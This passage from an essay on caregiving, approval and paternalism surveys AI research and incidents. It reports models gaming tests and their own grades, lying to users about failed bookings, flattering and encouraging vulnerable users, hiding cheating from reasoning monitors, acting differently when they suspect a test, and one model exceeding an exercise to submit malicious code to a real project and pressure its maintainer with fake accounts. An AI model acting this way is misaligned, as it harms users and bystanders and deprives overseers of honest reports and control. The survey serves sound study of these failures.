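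People can also try to change a loved one's behavior. In 1999 William Miller, Robert Meyers and Scott Tonigan reported a trial with 130 people who were worried about a drinker who refused treatment. One group learned to reward sobriety, to stop shielding the drinker from the consequences, and to look after themselves. In that group, 64% of the drinkers entered treatment. The figure was 30% when relatives prepared to confront the drinker together, and 13% when a therapist encouraged them to join Al-Anon, a support group for families of alcoholics.

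Al-Anon doesn't try to get drinkers into treatment, so that comparison is somewhat unfair. The successful program also taught several skills at once, and we can't tell how much of its success came from relatives no longer covering for the drinker. Still, relatives could affect the outcome by changing how they responded, much as the parents in SPACE did. This doesn't make them responsible for the drinking, any more than the parents were responsible for their children's anxiety disorders.

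### When the wish for approval makes things worse

The mother lying beside her daughter would behave differently in some situations depending on her motive.

| Situation | Wants to end the girl's distress | Wants to end her own distress | Wants the girl's affection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl is frightened at camp, out of earshot | Still tries to help | Tries not to think about it | Helps if the girl will know |
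| The girl's aunt could comfort her just as well | Lets the aunt do it | Lets the aunt do it | Goes herself |
| She learns that lying there keeps the fear going | Stops, if she thinks about next year | Carries on, unless the crying becomes bearable | Carries on, unless she expects forgiveness |

Byrnes's account of sympathy reward predicts a mixture of the first two motives, because going in and putting on headphones would both bring the mother relief. It also predicts that the more sympathy she felt, the more she would accommodate, unless something else stopped her.

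Under shard theory, a mother might have learned to want her daughter's comfort, her own peace or a goodnight hug. In each case, the theory predicts that her relief will build a habit of accommodating her daughter's fear. Family accommodation appears to fit this pattern, but the studies here didn't measure whether parents become more willing to accommodate after a quiet night. Parents would also accommodate more often if the child's fear were growing.

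If people refrain from drugging others because they want more for them than pleasure, we would expect the mother to stop once she understands the harm. The SPACE trial fits this prediction best, although parents needed twelve hours of help in addition to the facts.

The wish for approval predicts the third motive, and here it works against restraint. Picturing a friend's horror may keep a caregiver from using a drug. But a mother deciding whether to leave her frightened daughter's room pictures the girl's anger if she goes and her gratitude if she stays. Most relatives would call her devoted for staying. The wish for their approval therefore pushes her to stay.

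As Byrnes would expect, a man may decide not to fake an injury to keep his girlfriend at home if he imagines that she knows it's fake. Imagining her reaction is much less likely to stop him from moping for an extra day over a real disappointment, because he doesn't think of that as a trick. He imagines her seeing only that he is hurt, and being sorry.

Conditional regard works because the person on the receiving end wants approval too. A boy who cares a great deal what his father thinks will study harder after a bad grade leads to a silent dinner. When his grades improve, his father has a reason to go quiet again after the next bad one.

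## Experiments and incidents with AI trained on people's feelings or approval

The designer of an artificial agent chooses its reward, what it can perceive and what it can do, so researchers can vary these one at a time and see when the agent helps someone. Nobody, by contrast, can decide in advance what a father will find rewarding when his son brings home a bad grade.

### Agents coupled to a hungry partner

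Capuchin monkeys will share food through a mesh with a neighbor who has none. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, simulated this situation with two agents. The Possessor has food, while the Partner has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent gets food. The Possessor can eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass food, which makes the Partner's energy high.

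The reward is "homeostatic", meaning that an agent gains by keeping its body close to a healthy target. A number called the drive, *D*, measures how far the body is from that target, and the reward at each step is the fall in drive:

*r* = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

where β is a scaling constant. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Yoshida and Man coupled the two agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

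*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner)

Suppose β is 1, the Possessor has high energy and the Partner is hungry. Passing food lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, and the Possessor receives half of that, 1.47, as reward. Giving up its own meal leaves the Possessor with a 10% chance of going hungry, which lowers its expected reward by 0.29. Its expected reward is therefore about 1.18 for passing and zero for eating. Without the coupling, the expected reward for passing is −0.29, so the Possessor does better to eat.

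The trained agents behaved as this predicts. Possessors that could observe the Partner's energy but had no coupling almost never shared, and one of the pair soon starved. Coupled Possessors kept both agents alive. Those that couldn't observe the Partner's energy gave it far more food than it needed, while those that could passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry. Yoshida and Man found the same need for coupling in a corridor where the Possessor had to carry the food to the Partner, and in an open field where both agents could move.

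The failure of observation alone follows almost directly from the reward, since an uncoupled Possessor lost no reward when the Partner was hungry. So the result illustrates that someone can read people's needs well, as con artists do, without having a reason to meet them, but it doesn't show how human concern works.

In these environments, the Possessor could eat, pass food and, in the larger ones, move and pick food up. No action made the Partner seem fed without feeding it. The coupling also worked at any distance, so the Possessor couldn't escape its effect by walking away. These agents therefore lacked the maximizer's top two options in the example of the grieving friend, which were the drug and staying away.

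The reward also had a stopping point. In the larger environments, drive was the squared distance from a target energy level, so too much food was as bad as too little. A coupled agent therefore gains nothing by pushing its partner past the target, whereas the maximizer's reward kept rising as its friend became happier.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a later version in which the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from an "emotional expression", five numbers that each agent's energy produces automatically. The Possessor learned to read its own expressions and read the Partner's the same way. In the corridor, pairs lasted about 2,150 steps when the Possessor was coupled to this inferred state, and about 350 when it only observed the expression. Coupled pairs lasted about 1,630 steps even when the Possessor hadn't learned to read expressions,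 though the results varied widely. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected this and say it needs more study.

An agent whose reward depends on an expression could in principle gain by changing the expression alone, but here only food could change the Partner's expression.

### Agents that could satisfy themselves

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents a similar bodily reward and, in some runs, an easy way to cheat. Each agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. It also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75. The cheat was an action that reset all three needs to zero.

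One might expect a reward like this to be safe, because it has a ceiling. If we add up the falls in drive over an episode of *T* steps, everything in the middle cancels:

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ ≤ 0.75 (with *t* = *T*)

An agent that only presses the button can earn at most 0.75. Reaching the goal earns a separate reward of up to 1. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on every one by pressing the button once or twice and also reaching the goal. An agent that perfectly maximized its reward would therefore cheat a little and still reach the goal.

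The trained agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and in 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task in 0 of 20 runs with the button and in all 20 without it.

These agents wireheaded themselves by tampering with their own signal. The experiment included no partner, so it isn't direct evidence of whether an agent would wirehead someone else.

They weren't much like Olds's rats either. Where the needs grew slowly, agents pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from random choice. Their behavior stayed close to random throughout training. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. Metoyer concludes that they never learned the task, rather than learning it and then giving it up for the button. An occasional press kept their needs near zero, so opening a door probably brought too little relief for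 them to learn from it.

A small penalty for each press fixed the problem. Agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01 and in all 20 when it was 0.1. Byrnes thinks imagined disapproval acts as a similar penalty in people. But a small penalty was enough here because the button was worth so little. In a simplified version of the task, the best plan with the button beat the best plan without it by only 0.012. In the original example of the grieving friend, drugging beats talking by 9.

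Language models also take this shortcut when training allows it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own work. When one model was rewarded according to its own grades for its summaries, those grades rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the true score stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, the true score was about 0.20. The models inflated their grades much more for summaries than for judging whether a film review was positive, a question with a clear right answer. The question of whether another person is doing well seldom has such an answer. But these models, too, were raising their own signal.

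Combining the two designs would test whether an agent would wirehead others. Yoshida and Man's Possessor could have an extra action that made the Partner look fed without feeding it. In the corridor, delivering a meal takes at least six steps, while this action would take one. A Possessor whose reward depended on the Partner's expression should learn to use it, at least until the Partner starved.

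### Training on a simulated user's mood

Language models can give false comfort without any special tool, because any reply can contain a lie. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to comfort people by rewarding it for how a simulated user felt. A second language model plays the user, with a personality, a story about what has gone wrong and a hidden goal for the conversation. After each reply, this second model estimates the user's reaction and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. The training instructions tell the model being trained that it is chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

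This is nearly a pure form of Byrnes's sympathy reward. The simulation also ends with the conversation, so the score can't fall later if the comfort turns out to be false.

The training succeeded by its own measure, raising the model's average score on 100 new scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's math ability declined only slightly. The model learned to praise users more and talk more about their feelings. It seldom gave advice, but its advice began to improve users' moods instead of lowering them.

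Wang and colleagues checked whether the model wrote longer replies to get higher scores, one form of reward hacking, and found little sign of it. They also had another language model rate the replies for empathy, insight and practical help. They don't report any test of whether the praise was deserved or the comfort was true. That omission might matter a good deal, given the hidden goals of the 500 simulated users in training.

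| What the simulated user secretly wanted | Users |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they were not at fault | 66 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |
| Help to reflect on themselves and grow | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy and not just comfort | 64 |
| Someone to listen | 63 |
| An explanation of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that would really help | 58 |

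The model could score higher with the 123 users who wanted agreement or praise by giving it to them whether or not they had earned it. For example, if a man had missed his sister's wedding and wanted to hear that anyone would have done the same, telling him so would raise the score. But another 132 users wanted self-reflection or criticism, and flattery should have scored badly with them, so this reward doesn't simply teach a model to flatter everyone.

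The users were also fairly easy to please. Wang and colleagues note that general encouragement could cheer them up even when it didn't address their hidden goal. The same model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when tested on stricter users, who responded well only to replies that addressed the goal. A model trained with strict users from the start scored only 44.7 with them, perhaps because it received too little positive feedback to learn from.

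Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, object that in this kind of simulation the same model plays the user and scores the conversation, which leaves room for collusion. They trained a companion model with separate judges for empathy and for sounding human. They first used an off-the-shelf model to judge how human the replies sounded, but the reward kept rising while the replies became strange, so they trained their own judge.

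Zhang and colleagues' empathy judge first infers what a user needs, then checks whether the reply meets that need better than a reference reply does. They distrust what users say they want, because someone who asks for enthusiasm may prefer calm, practical help when under stress. That is often true of people, but a model that learns to favor its own inference over the user's stated wishes is already somewhat paternalistic.

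### Training on users' approval

A simpler reward is the thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did an early study of this reward, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using models that are small and old by today's standards. They had a safety-trained model talk with simulated users and repeatedly trained it towards the conversations those users liked.

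In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users described a temptation such as taking drugs or stealing. Some of them gave a thumbs-up only to replies that encouraged it, and the model learned to encourage them.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Williams and colleagues had described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but they report that the result didn't rely on that exact description. An average over all users would hardly show the problem, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language missed most of it.

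Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but made little difference to its behavior. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

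Williams and colleagues also let the model write private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful reply by citing the user's well-being, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit, although its training had rewarded approval rather than well-being. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. Caregivers' explanations of their own lies can be unreliable in the same way.

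No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. Later work has studied real users and other weaknesses of feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) finds that a few malicious users can get a model to repeat false information to everyone just by rating its replies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes what people believe and do. This separation is useful because a model that manipulates more often is not necessarily better at it.

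### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. Users had posted examples of the model praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it.

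The incident is the closest real-world counterpart to the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. People noticed the flattery within days because it was crude and widespread. A model that flattered only one user in fifty would have been much harder to catch.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an agreeable model, with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers.

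### Sycophancy and dependence

In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported sycophancy in 11 leading models, which endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments with 1,604 people, some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and trusted it more.

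So people liked the flattery that made them worse at settling a quarrel, much as anxious children wanted their parents to keep accommodating their fears. A company that trains its model on such ratings will get more flattery unless something else in the training counteracts it.

The evidence about dependence is weaker. In a 2025 study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and socialized less with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

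### Conversations that weaken users' judgment

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. They call this potential "disempowerment" and distinguish it from actual harm, which a single conversation seldom reveals.

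To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations. More than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. The one-in-6,000 figure below comes from a BOOM news report on the study, *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

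| What the conversation showed | How common |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to take over the user's actions | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that the user had really adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had really acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user, such as someone in a crisis | About 1 in 300 |

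These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind. The problem is also more common in the conversations most like caregiving. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. Some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof. Other users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. A few users later regretted sending messages it had written, and one cluster of conversations included the phrase "it wasn't me".

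Users usually asked for this and built on what Claude told them, so it is quite unlike secretly drugging someone. It is closer to having a friend who always takes your side, though researchers don't have a comparable figure for how often friends do that. If a woman tells her sister that a colleague is plotting against her, the sister may well say he sounds awful. But the sister has probably met some of the woman's colleagues, and will hear about it next month if the plot comes to nothing.

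Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. According to The Decoder, reducing sycophancy alone won't solve the problem. This fits what the researchers saw, because Claude can disempower a man by writing all his messages to his girlfriend, even if it never flatters him.

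Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had chosen to rate. Possible explanations include changes in Claude, in who submits ratings, and in how willing those people are to confide in it. Anthropic says that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The study measured potential harm but not benefit, so it can't confirm or refute that claim.

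### What the developers' rules require

Developers now publish rules against both smothering users and pleasing them too much. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. It rules out even white lies. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, so Claude need not teach someone who asks for code how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares whether the person has other sources of support.

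OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models not to flatter users or always agree with them. Since October 2025, it has also told models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

Christian defends parents on the grounds that a grown child would be grateful. Whether a user would endorse a reply on reflection is a similar and sensible standard, but a thumbs-up can't measure it because it records how the reply felt, not what the user thinks of it a year later.

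The rules can also conflict. Suppose a man asks an assistant to write his fiftieth message to the same woman. If it does, he may never learn to talk to her himself. But if it declines and suggests that he try, it overrides an adult's clear request, as the participants in the hint experiment did when they withheld hints. The rules leave the choice to the model's judgment. A good friend might write the message and ask him what he had wanted to say.

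Evidence that models follow these rules comes mostly from the developers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI designed the test and graded it automatically. The company also estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would have been around 1.2 million people at the time.

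Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from a month before Anthropic published its constitution, so their results can't show whether the constitution has helped. Repeating the analysis on newer models would show whether the rates have fallen. Researchers would learn more by asking the same users a few months later whether they were glad of the advice and whether they had anyone else to ask.

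## Arguments for and against the same restraint appearing in AI

Most people who would never drug a friend hold back because of what they want for the friend, or because they would be ashamed, rather than because of a written rule. Developers can write rules against flattery and manipulation, but researchers disagree about whether training could give an AI system similar motives.

### How an AI could learn to care

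Suppose a developer rewards a model for helping people in trouble, and a widower asks it for help with a eulogy. If the model thinks about him and what his wife was like, suggests a better opening and is rewarded, shard theory implies that it becomes a little more inclined to attend to people like him. After thousands of such conversations, it might want them to be all right and have no interest in the reward itself.

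The same reward could also strengthen a habit of working out what the grader wants to read, if the model was doing that when it earned the reward. Turner accepts the same point about the diner who walks in thinking of how rewarding the pizza will be. The argument for transfer therefore depends on models thinking mostly about people during training, which may not be true of a model that knows a lot about grading.

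Language models also learn from human writing, most of which takes for granted that you shouldn't secretly drug a friend. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes says that imitating humans is why these models already behave, to some extent, as if they wanted approval. But people also write approvingly about kind lies, so a model that absorbed human attitudes would absorb our exceptions too.

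Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano thinks that if we were trying to help some creatures and they really disliked our method, normal people would say we should try a different one. He is surely right about what people would say, but changing the method protects people only if they know about the new one and can object to it too. When patients in Norwegian nursing homes spat out their pills, the staff switched to hiding the pills in food.

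### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in a Las Vegas speech in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects capable AI agents to try to stay alive and gain control, and he doubts that people can stop them by dominating them. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He also thinks most AI mothers would choose to keep the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Turner's trash-collecting robot similarly leaves its reward button alone because it judges a change to its values by its current values.

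TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026) describes Hinton repeating the proposal and cognitive scientists debating it. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (October 2026) raised the same idea of an AI that is more like a mother than an obedient assistant. Hinton doesn't think present systems are like this. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports his view that these systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not our well-being.

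In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré asks whether maternal instinct exists. If it doesn't, and mothers learn to love babies largely by looking after them, then "instinct" is the wrong word for what Hinton wants AI to have. But his proposal becomes a little more practical, because developers could try to teach AI what mothers learn.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that AI lacks. TechCentral.ie agrees and adds that people appeal to motherhood because nobody has a satisfying engineering answer to controlling AI. That seems fair, since Hinton's speech set a goal but gave no method for reaching it.

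Thagard's objection shows that an AI wouldn't have a human mother's feelings. To show that an AI couldn't care for anyone, he would need the much stronger claim that nothing can care without this chemistry. Facts about human mothers can't establish that. Critics quoted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agree with Thagard but think AI lacks more than the chemistry. They regard simulated emotion as strategic, which is a reason to worry about a machine that displays concern to get something.

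Human physiology also makes mothers tired. Most of the caregivers on record who drugged someone wanted quiet. An AI night nurse doesn't need sleep, so it would lack the most common reason for giving a sedative, although the care home that paid for it might still want its residents kept quiet.

A mother's authority over her baby is a worse problem for Hinton's comparison than her chemistry. She decides what the baby eats, when it sleeps and who may hold it, without asking, because it can't answer. The baby controls her mainly by crying, and Thomas Walker's mother stopped his crying with opium. A baby loses that control as soon as its mother has an easy way to silence it, and a very capable AI would have many ways to silence us.

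Babies also grow up. Christian defends everyday paternalism on the grounds that the grown child would be grateful, and most parents hand over decisions as the child learns to make them. A mother who was always far more intelligent than her children might never see a reason to hand them over. She could go on treating an adult child's refusal of a drug the way the parents in Darwall's example treat a toddler's refusal of broccoli, only as a sign that he will be upset.

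Hinton could answer that he is trying to keep people alive, and that an overbearing mother is better than extinction. That is true, but his proposal could then keep people alive without producing any restraint. A grown daughter looking after a competent father is a better model of restraint, because she may know more about his medicine than he does and still needs his permission. However, this model doesn't solve Hinton's problem, since the father can't make her do anything.

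### Why human kindness might not carry over

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that training would produce kindness like ours. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making it easier to form alliances. Soares points out that a mind could win allies without caring about anyone, such as by keeping a reputation for honesty or letting others inspect its thinking.

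He also thinks human kindness has many adjustable details, including how far we adopt other people's goals, how long our patience lasts and what we count as cheating. Evolution set these details in a particular kind of brain. For example, people may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone's pain is painful. An AI that understood people with separate machinery could predict exactly how horrified a drugged friend would be, but the prediction might not give the AI any reason to reject the plan.

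Soares expects further trouble when an AI examines its own values. It might notice that a smiling person in front of the camera triggers its kindness but people far away do not. A human who noticed this might decide to care about distant people too, while the AI might resolve the conflict by dropping the kindness. He admits that each of his examples is implausible on its own, but argues more generally that small differences in how a mind settles such conflicts could greatly change what it does.

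Soares's argument is strongest against a mind that starts from nothing. Language models begin by copying people, so they pick up many of the details of human kindness, at least in what they write. Restraint may also require fewer of those details than kindness as a whole. An AI that always asked before changing someone's body or beliefs would protect a grieving friend even if it lacked our patience. But it would need an exception for a father with dementia who can't understand the question, and the details Soares worries about would matter in deciding how far that exception went.

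Byrnes thinks the answer depends on what kind of system advanced AI turns out to be, and considers three cases.

| Kind of system | Whether Byrnes expects approval reward |
|---|---|
| Agents built mainly on reinforcement learning, which learn from reward | No, unless programmers write it into the reward |
| Utility maximizers, which pick whatever best serves a fixed goal | No, and he sees no way to fit it in under the usual assumptions |
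| Systems based on language models | They behave somewhat as if they had it, and he doesn't know whether that would last |

To give a reinforcement learning agent this restraint, programmers would have to write code that nobody yet knows how to write. Such agents are nearly always rewarded for what they do, whereas Byrnes thinks a person's brain also rewards and penalizes thoughts. An AI also wouldn't grow up at human speed, in a human body, among other people. Byrnes expects competition between developers to get in the way even if the engineering worked.

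Byrnes reports that pessimists call language models' apparent wish for approval fake or brittle, while optimists find the pessimists' arguments confusing. He writes "Beats me," and left the dispute to others because he didn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI. Today's strongest systems are language models that developers have also trained heavily with reward, so they are the case where we most need an answer.

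Approval reward could also make an AI's values less stable. Byrnes thinks people mostly want to have whatever desires would impress their friends and idols, so they are fairly relaxed about their desires changing. An agent without approval reward would protect its goals, but one with it might, on reflection, rewrite itself more thoroughly than any person could. It could then lose any restraint that approval reward had given it.

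### Training pressure, and a model that knew better

Children also learn under pressure from rewards, and the economist's daughter who was rewarded for each trip to the toilet soon found the loophole. But a developer can put a model through far more rewarded attempts at narrow tasks than any child will make, and the effects can spread beyond those tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe a 2025 Anthropic result in which models learned reward hacking on coding tasks and then misbehaved on unrelated ones. RLVER and the sycophantic GPT-4o update show what can happen when the reward is someone's mood or approval.

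In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations. According to AISI (2026), no one was harmed.

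Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the incident without internet access. They edited the summary the model used to track its work, inserting up to 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or paused it to ask what it thought.

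With about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Evidence about a real person stopped none of the attacks, but adding a direct prohibition stopped most of them. If concern for the maintainer had been holding the model back, the evidence should have had a much larger effect. We can't be sure how much the prohibition did by itself, because the researchers tested it only in combination with the evidence.

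The model often explained away what it had read. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favored the view that the maintainer was simulated, and they call this motivated reasoning. In Byrnes's account, people do something similar to escape a painful feeling when they persuade themselves that a sufferer is fine or doesn't matter. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model was instead biased towards finishing its task, but their evidence is indirect because they had no access to its training.

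Other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same gap between what they said and what they did, although for some the gap depended on the question's wording. Opus 5.5 did not attack.

The maintainer was a stranger who stood between the model and its goal, in an exercise that consisted of attacking things. Nobody had asked the model to look after anyone, so these results are weak evidence of how it would treat a person it was comforting. But they do weaken the argument from human writing, because Mythos 5 had absorbed the usual human view of harming bystanders well enough to state it when asked, yet acted against it, as parents do when they tell lies they disapprove of.

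In a closer test, researchers would ask a model to keep a simulated nursing home resident calm overnight and give it control of a sedative. They could vary whether they tell the model that the resident would object, and separately ask it whether giving the drug would be right.

Developers can also retrain an AI by changing what they reward, which is more direct than any way of changing a tired parent's behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task as problems behind this incident and three others.

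### What an AI could do, and who would notice

A chatbot can flatter, reassure and lie at any hour with almost no effort, though it can't slip a drug into someone's tea. In the original example of the grieving friend, talking took the caregiver 2 units of effort and drugging took 1. If neither took any effort, the totals would be 1 for talking, 9 for drugging and 0 for staying away. A tireless maximizer with no drug would therefore talk to the friend, while most human maximizers in its position would stay away. If it had the drug, or a lie that worked as well, it would still prefer that to talking by 8.

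Being unable to do something can easily look like choosing not to do it. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The researchers also read the models' reasoning to find out why the models stopped when they did.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
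|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something was in its way. Olds was similarly unworried about lovers with pushbuttons because they would first need surgery. Restraint that depends on an obstacle might end once the obstacle is gone. Five models mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds or harmful, which is partial evidence against this worry if their written reasoning reflects why they stopped.

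Even the good scores are hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. The idea that someone was testing its conduct appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It appeared far more often with Anthropic's later models, which attacked far less. Those models may have better values, or they may have held back because they suspected a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret for a different reason, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

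An AI might be easier to catch than a friend because it acts so many times. If each secret manipulation has a 1% chance of discovery and one discovery exposes all the others, then after 54 manipulations the chance of exposure passes 5/12. Above that level, real disapproval was enough to protect the grieving friend. The risk of exposure restrains the AI only if it minds disapproval. The calculation also assumes that the AI treats everyone alike, but the model in Williams's experiments picked out the 2% of users who would welcome bad advice.

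Developers can read a model's reasoning, which no friend can do with a caregiver. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) recounts that when researchers made a monitor of this reasoning part of the training reward, models under strong pressure kept cheating and learned to write reasoning that hid it. Asking models whether they cheated isn't a reliable alternative, because AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat and that the models did not reliably admit it.

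### Learning from other agents

Unlike a human caregiver, an AI agent may work alongside hundreds of copies of itself. Vaid ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among such agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It also received instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report a task it couldn't complete.

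Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents had no further training in between, so the model itself hadn't changed.

The agents gave up the rule before they had ever broken it, as Byrnes's account predicts for the nurse who moves to a ward where sedation is routine. A single sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating to 30 of 68 agents with no teammate's work to copy, against 4 of 68 in a comparison group. A chat message in which the cheating teammate recommended the cheat made no difference, so teammates' approval doesn't quite explain why the agents gave up the rule.

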